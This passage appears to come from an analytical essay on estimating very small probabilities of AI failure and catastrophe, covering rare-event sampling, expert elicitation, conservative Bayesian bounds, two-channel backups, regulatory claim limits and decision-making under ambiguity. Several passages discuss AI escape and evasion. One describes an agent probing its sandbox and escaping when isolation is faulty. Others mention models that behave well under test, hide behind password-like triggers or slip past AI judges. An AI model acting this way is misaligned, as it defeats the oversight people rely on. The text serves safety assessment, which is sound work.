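These forecasts assume that the test queries resemble the ones in deployment and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Suppose the most dangerous kind of query makes up 1 in 20,000 of all queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five, but a test of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of including one. If the test included none, its ten worst queries would all be of safer kinds, and they might fit a straight line closely but still produce a wrong forecast.

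Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was already too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic would require more than six.

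Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and they train the model so that forecasts from the test to the deployment become more accurate. They block changes that improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error on new inputs fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they only trained the model to be safer. The worst-case risk also fell. This is promising, but the simulated deployment presumably has to contain the rare kinds of query that the small test lacks, so someone still has to think of those queries or collect them.

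Extrapolation has one advantage over importance sampling, which causes many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. The hacking tests that turned out to have internet access are an example.

### Multilevel splitting

Another way to reach a rare failure is to approach it in stages. Multilevel splitting gives every trial a score for how close it has come to failing and sets a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the failure itself. The probability of failure is then a product of much larger ones:

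P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(failure | reached the last level)

If 40% of trials get from each level to the next, 15 levels are enough to reach a probability of about one in a million (0.4¹⁵ ≈ 0.000001). At each level, the tester discards the trials that fell short, copies the rest to restore the original number, and varies the copies at random so that they spread out again. The levels don't need to be independent, unlike the branches of a fault tree, because the tester measures each probability among trials that passed the earlier levels.

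Liu and colleagues use a version of this for whole responses. They pause the model several times while it writes, make extra copies of the drafts that seem to be heading for a failure, and drop some of the others. The copies split the original's weight equally, so a draft that stands for 1 in 1,000 responses becomes ten drafts that stand for 1 in 10,000 each. On a small model that writes children's stories, the true probability of a toxic story was 12.4 in a million, and the average of 40 estimates was 12.9 in a million. But single estimates varied by more than the probability itself, and ordinary sampling would have needed only about twice as many stories to be as accurate.

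All the text in their method also comes from the original model, so a company that later widens its definition of a harmful answer can reuse the old samples. When Liu and colleagues did this, their estimates stayed within about 15% of the true value. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition, one of them Angell and colleagues', were about 60% too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to activations instead of text. The method, tested on Wu and Hilton's small models, starts with 2,000 sets of activations and moves them step by step towards the region where the model would output the target token. The moves depend on an assumption about how common extreme activations are. On the hardest kind of input, 1 of 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with the paper's usual assumption, compared with 11 of 12 when the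 researchers assumed a bell curve. The search can also reach activations that no real text would produce.

### A scoring rule for tiny probabilities

The same paper introduces a scoring rule for comparing such estimates. Squared error, as in the Brier score, barely registers mistakes about tiny probabilities, while rules that use logarithms or ratios break down if a method returns zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the new rule gives a penalty of

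p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The penalties below are for ε close to zero.

| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
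|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The best method depended on α. When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates more, recombining activations did best, because its errors tend to be overestimates. Importance sampling came last under both settings. Without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, it often failed to find any input that produced the target and returned zero.

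Some of these differences may be noise. A token with a probability of one in a billion appeared about four times in the 4.3 billion runs that supplied the "true" values, so the value for such a token has a standard error of about 48%. When the researchers left out the least reliable values, splitting no longer came out ahead in some comparisons.

A developer who uses a rule like this should choose α before seeing the results, because afterwards it's easy to pick a value that favours a convenient estimate. The rule also requires a true probability to compare with, so it can't grade a panel's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

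### From bad outputs to catastrophes

All these ways of measuring a failure rate require a definition of the failure precise enough for a computer to apply. As with wrongly recorded forecasts, the harmless answers that an AI judge flags by mistake can easily outnumber the real failures. People can recheck the flagged answers, but they won't see the harmful ones the judge missed. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't recognise.

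Evaluators also have to choose which inputs to test. A failure rate of one in a million for ordinary users may not predict the rate for attackers, who change their approach until something works. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test is even harder to evaluate. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every input it might receive in deployment some chance of appearing. This could reveal that some input would make the model do something catastrophic, but the resulting probability wouldn't be its failure rate in real use. If the model waits for a signal as hard to guess as a password, importance sampling will probably never find that signal. Activation extrapolation might not need to find it, but so far the method has worked only moderately well on tiny models with single-token outputs.

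Even a perfect measurement would give the rate of bad outputs, not the rate of catastrophes. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of one in a million means about 900,000 bad responses a year. If the panel thinks these responses together have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year, it implies that each has, on average, about a 1 in 900 billion chance. Nobody can measure that chance by sampling text, because it depends on who receives the response, what else they need, and whether anyone stops them. Risk models split the path from response to catastrophe into smaller steps, but most of the numbers for those steps still come from human judgment.

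A measured rate, like a rough risk model, is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total risk. If a new safeguard cuts harmful responses from one in a million to one in ten million, it should cut the risk from those responses about tenfold, whatever the chance that any one of them leads to a catastrophe. This assumes that the remaining responses are no more dangerous than the ones it blocked. A safeguard that stops careless users but not determined attackers would reduce the rate much more than the risk.

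## Other questions to put to experts, and decisions without a point estimate

Even if we could measure bad outputs perfectly, people would still have to judge how likely those outputs are to cause a catastrophe. An analyst can ask a panel of experts an easier question, such as how sure they are that a risk lies below some limit, rather than ask for one tiny number, and then calculate the rest.

### Bands and upper limits

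The simplest change is to ask the panel to choose a band, such as "between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million", instead of a single number. The experts then don't have to distinguish a risk of 2 in a million from one of 4 in a million, which nobody can do. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use order-of-magnitude bands in a framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

Multiplying probability bands increases the ratio between their upper and lower limits. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the product is between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million. The choice of bands may also affect the answers, as question format did in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public. If the lowest band on a form is "below 1%", a panellist who thinks the probability is 1 in 200 gives the same answer as one who thinks it is 1 in 200 million.

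An analyst can instead ask for an upper limit and a confidence level, such as "95% sure that the probability is below 1 in 10,000". Because 95% is not an extreme probability, organisers can test whether an expert's 95% limits hold about 19 times out of 20 on questions with known answers. However, this leaves a 5% chance that the probability is above the limit. The worst-case bound treats failure as certain in that case, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1 in 20.

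### Conservative Bayesian inference

Successful tests can lower that figure. A Bayesian analysis normally starts from a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one point. The analyst then considers every prior that fits the expert's answer and uses the one that gives the highest probability of failure after the tests.

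Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Before any tests, the worst prior is the one behind the worst-case bound, with 95% at 1 in 10,000 and 5% on certain failure. After n successes, the worst prior moves the 5% to a failure probability z, low enough for the monitor to have passed the tests by luck but high enough to matter. After 1,000 successes, z is about 1 in 900. With y for the expert's 1 in 10,000, the probability that the monitor misses the next request is at most

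[0.95 × y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.05 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [0.95 × (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.05 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

where the analyst picks the z that makes the result as large as possible. The right-hand column below adds one more belief, that there is a 50% chance the monitor has no faults at all.

| Successful tests | Highest probability of missing the next request | The same, with a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
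| 100 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 37,000 |

The first hundred successful tests lower the figure sharply, because they rule out the very bad monitors that account for most of its initial value. After that, the figure in the middle column levels off just above 1 in 10,000, because the expert never said that the failure probability might be lower. The figure in the right-hand column keeps falling, and would reach one in a million after about 260,000 successful tests.

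The expert could also reach a figure below 1 in 10,000 by stating a second belief, such as the chance that the failure probability is below 1 in a million. Bishop and colleagues don't recommend this, because experts are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. They think experts would be more comfortable judging the chance that a system has no faults, because that judgment can rest on evidence such as a simple design and a mathematical proof.

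The result applies only to the next request. An analyst who wants the chance of surviving a million requests must find the worst prior for that question separately. Even a small correlation between failures can make the answer too optimistic. Few people would give a large language model a 50% chance of having no faults, but they might give those odds to a short program that cuts a network connection.

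### A tested system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine a belief of this kind with an ordinary failure rate. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems that can each shut it down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might have been able to make that claim.

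Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems is an unsafe way to estimate how often both fail, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1% of emergencies are unusually hard, and each system fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Each then fails in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, and multiplying gives one in a million. But even if the systems fail independently of each other within the hard emergencies, both fail in 1 of 10,000 emergencies. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, consider it about as difficult to work out how dependent two such systems' failures are as to assess the combined system from scratch.

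Littlewood and Rushby replace the backup's failure rate with the probability that it has any fault that could ever make it fail. A backup without such faults always works, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and backup has a fault)

= P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the emergency. Learning that the main system has failed may suggest that the emergency is a hard one, but it doesn't make a fault in the backup any more likely. However, the analyst has to assume that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does, which is usually far too pessimistic. If the main system fails in 1 of 1,000 emergencies and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault, both fail in at most 1 of 100,000 emergencies.

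This reasoning requires the assessors to know the two probabilities. In practice they estimate them, and the estimates can be linked. If the main system fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the backup's designers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something defeats both systems at once:

C + (1 − C) × P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

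They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which brings the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If both of the other probabilities were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. The method can't support a total of 1 in a million unless the assessors give C a value smaller than that.

An incident with an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows that C has to cover whether the rest of the system acts on a simple monitor's alarm. Two engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the plane's warning computer acted on its alarm only if both pump computers had failed.

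The chance of a fault in the backup is still an elicited judgment, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience making it. But 1 in 100 is much less extreme than one in a million, and mistakes about it do less damage. If assessors of backups were wrong 27% of the time, as people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were in one of Slovic and colleagues' experiments, the product in the example would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,000. That error is serious, but far smaller than the one those people made at odds of a million to one.

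A backup also adds false alarms, since either system can now cause an unnecessary shutdown. This costs money at a reactor, but it could kill patients if the system being shut down is an AI that runs a hospital's equipment.

### Whether an AI safeguard could be the backup

Most safeguards on AI systems couldn't fill this role. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is a trained model with errors that nobody can list, so it has a failure rate and can't plausibly be called fault-free. The same is true of a second language model that monitors the first. Developers can measure how often both fail together, but they can't multiply two small failure rates and treat the product as an upper bound on joint failures.

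Better candidates are a physical switch, a fixed spending limit, or a short program that allows connections only to approved addresses. Engineers can test these exhaustively or prove that they meet their specifications. They can check that no data leaves through a particular cable, but not that nothing harmful leaves the building, because a person could leave and act on a plan that the AI system wrote. The bound therefore applies to only one route to catastrophe.

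Simple safeguards can also have basic faults, like the misconfigured isolation in Anthropic's hacking tests. Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption would have been realistic there, because isolation that isn't switched on fails every time.

An AI agent might look for weaknesses in the backup, which the main protection system at Sizewell can't do. Suppose an agent tries to break out in 1 of 1,000 tests with fault-free isolation as the backup, and the isolation has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault. The formula multiplies these to get 1 in 100,000. But if the agent probes its surroundings and always escapes when it finds a fault, the true probability is close to 1 in 100. The two factors can be multiplied only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the isolation has a fault, so testers would also have to observe it in isolation that they have deliberately weakened.

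### Limits on what regulators will credit

Regulators can refuse to accept very small failure probabilities. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this for computers that protect nuclear plants. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, sets the lowest failure probability that an operator can justify for any single system at 1 in 10,000 each time the system is called on. Without a strong justification, the operator can't claim a probability below about 3 in 10. To claim a lower one, it must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent experts searched the finished product for faults. ONR leaves room for a lower limit if software engineering improves.

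The guide also advises inspectors to be wary when an operator multiplies the risk reductions claimed for several weak systems to get one large reduction, because the same software fault could affect all of them. For minor systems that fall outside the full requirements, the combined claim should be no better than about 1 in 10.

A plant operator can still justify a very small yearly probability by multiplying two larger numbers that are each much easier to support. If an emergency that requires a shutdown happens once a century and the protection system fails 1 time in 10,000, an unprotected emergency has a probability of one in a million per year. An AI developer could try the same, but would need evidence that its systems attempt something catastrophic only once a century.

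The international standard IEC 61508, which many industries use for electronic safety systems, sorts these systems into four safety integrity levels, each a band one order of magnitude wide. The table shows how many demands software must have handled without a failure to qualify based on past use, according to the standard's guidance as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

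| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Demands needed, 95% confidence | Demands needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures in the 95% column come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each band. There is no fifth level, so a developer cannot claim one in a million per demand. ONR is stricter still and expects level 4 methods behind a claim of 1 in 10,000, the least demanding end of the level 4 band.

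Daniels and Tudor reject the idea of a failure rate for software. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Just before that, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of about 1 in 12,000 per hour on its failure rate. The example is a good reason to distrust a long clean record under unchanging conditions, including for AI agents that build up memories over months. It is a weaker reason to give up on probability, because a tester who varied the date would have found the fault.

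Claim limits also have a drawback. Consultants who reviewed the subject for ONR found that plants' risk models mix cautious figures for software with best estimates for everything else. Software failures can then artificially dominate the results, which may draw attention away from pumps and valves that are more likely to fail. They also concluded that no single method estimates software reliability accurately enough, so modellers have no obvious replacement for the cautious figures.

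An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, for example that no safety case may assume a trained safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 100 attacks. Regulators would have to use judgment to set the limit, but they would do so once and openly, instead of arguing about a new tiny probability in every safety case.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Someone choosing a policy may not need a probability in the usual sense. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends asking two further questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

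Lohn explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so your Belief that you will roll a star, in the technical sense of support from evidence, is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between the two is your ignorance. Going only by the sides you have seen, you might instead put the probability at 1 in 3.

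An expert on AI can likewise divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the matching probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The table applies these formulas to two panels that would both answer "one in a million".

| | Well-informed panel | Ignorant panel |
|---|---|---|
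| Certainty of catastrophe | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 99.9999% | about 0.1% |
| Ignorance | 0 | 99.9% |
| Probability by Lohn's formula | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Plausibility | 1 in a million | about 99.9% |

The well-informed panel has strong evidence that the system is safe, while the ignorant one has hardly any evidence either way. A company that hears only "one in a million" can't tell them apart, but the answers to Lohn's extra questions would reveal the difference. Those answers could also explain some disagreements. By Lohn's arithmetic, a group that gives a 25% chance of extinction and a group that gives 0.1% could see equally little evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

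The calculations that follow are less convincing. For the ignorant panel, the formula divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the tiny amount of evidence. Dividing it evenly instead would make the panel's probability about 50%. Combining experts' answers creates similar problems. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the techniques can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that experts' statements about the strength of evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities. The two questions are still worth asking, even if nobody uses the answers in a formula.

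### Ranges and break-even points

Another approach, called imprecise probability, uses a range of ordinary probabilities instead of a single one. De Finetti's definition assumes that you have one price at which you would buy or sell a bet. With little evidence, you might have a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling. You might pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth a million dollars if the catastrophe happens, and refuse to sell one for less than $1,000. Your probability then ranges from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000.

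A test result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises both ends of this range, to about one in a million and one in 100, but the range is still four orders of magnitude wide. If you start with "anywhere between 0% and 100%", no such result will narrow the range, so you have to rule out some probabilities at the start to learn anything. Both ends of the range are also elicited judgments, and a cautious decision-maker will care most about the upper end.

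A range of probabilities is useful when every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and the government values preventing a death at $10 million, so the loss is $10 trillion. A safeguard that would remove the risk for a year is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe that year exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by $10 trillion.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Choice if the risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 |
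|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Buy |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Depends on the probability |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | Don't buy |

The government can settle two of the three cases without a better estimate. For the $1 billion safeguard, it might pay for evidence about whether the risk is above 1 in 10,000, which is easier than estimating the risk itself. This approach generalizes Karger's advice to repeat a calculation with both the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

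The method fails if the range is too narrow or the safeguard is less effective than assumed. If the safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk, every break-even probability is ten times higher, and the $100,000 safeguard barely pays for itself at the bottom of the range.

### When high stakes make small probabilities decisive

The break-even probability falls as the potential loss grows. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which grew out of a preprint with Matthew Connolly, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main target is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

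Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. If wrongly dismissing AI risk could lead to everyone's death, people who dismiss it need a very strong case, including a realistic estimate of the chance that they are mistaken.

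Price uses airline safety as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on what would be acceptable for AI that threatens the species. A single 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths among eight billion people. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, but if the world took that chance every day for ten years, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,700.

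Pascal's mugging is still a problem for tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. If an advocate also counts 10¹⁵ people who might live in the future, the expected loss rises to about 1,000 lives. The advocate can raise the stakes by imagining a larger future, and nobody can measure whether the probability is one in a trillion or a million times smaller.

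One reply is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold. But if the threshold is one in a million, a company could divide a 1 in 1,000 risk into a few thousand smaller ones and ignore them all. Another reply is that probabilities should shrink as claims grow, since a person can invent a disaster a thousand times larger without any more evidence for it. This seems sensible, but no one knows how fast they should shrink, and the mugger's argument fails only if they shrink fast enough. Price suggests relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. That helps to distinguish engineers who warn about a seal from strangers who invent threats, but experts have no special skill at telling a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

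High stakes also magnify errors in estimating the harm an action might do. Suppose an advocate says that pausing AI development would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 expected lives. An opponent replies that the pause would delay defences against pandemics and raise the probability by two in a million. If both are right, the pause causes a net loss of 8,000 expected lives. If either figure is wrong by a factor of ten, as it easily could be, the net effect may be a gain instead.

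Allowing for flaws in the reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because it raises both the tiny probability that an action prevents a catastrophe and the tiny probability that it causes one. This is mostly not a problem for a cheap monitor on an AI system, because it is hard to think of a way the monitor could cause a catastrophe. But a worldwide pause would affect so many things that people can argue it has a tiny chance of doing either.
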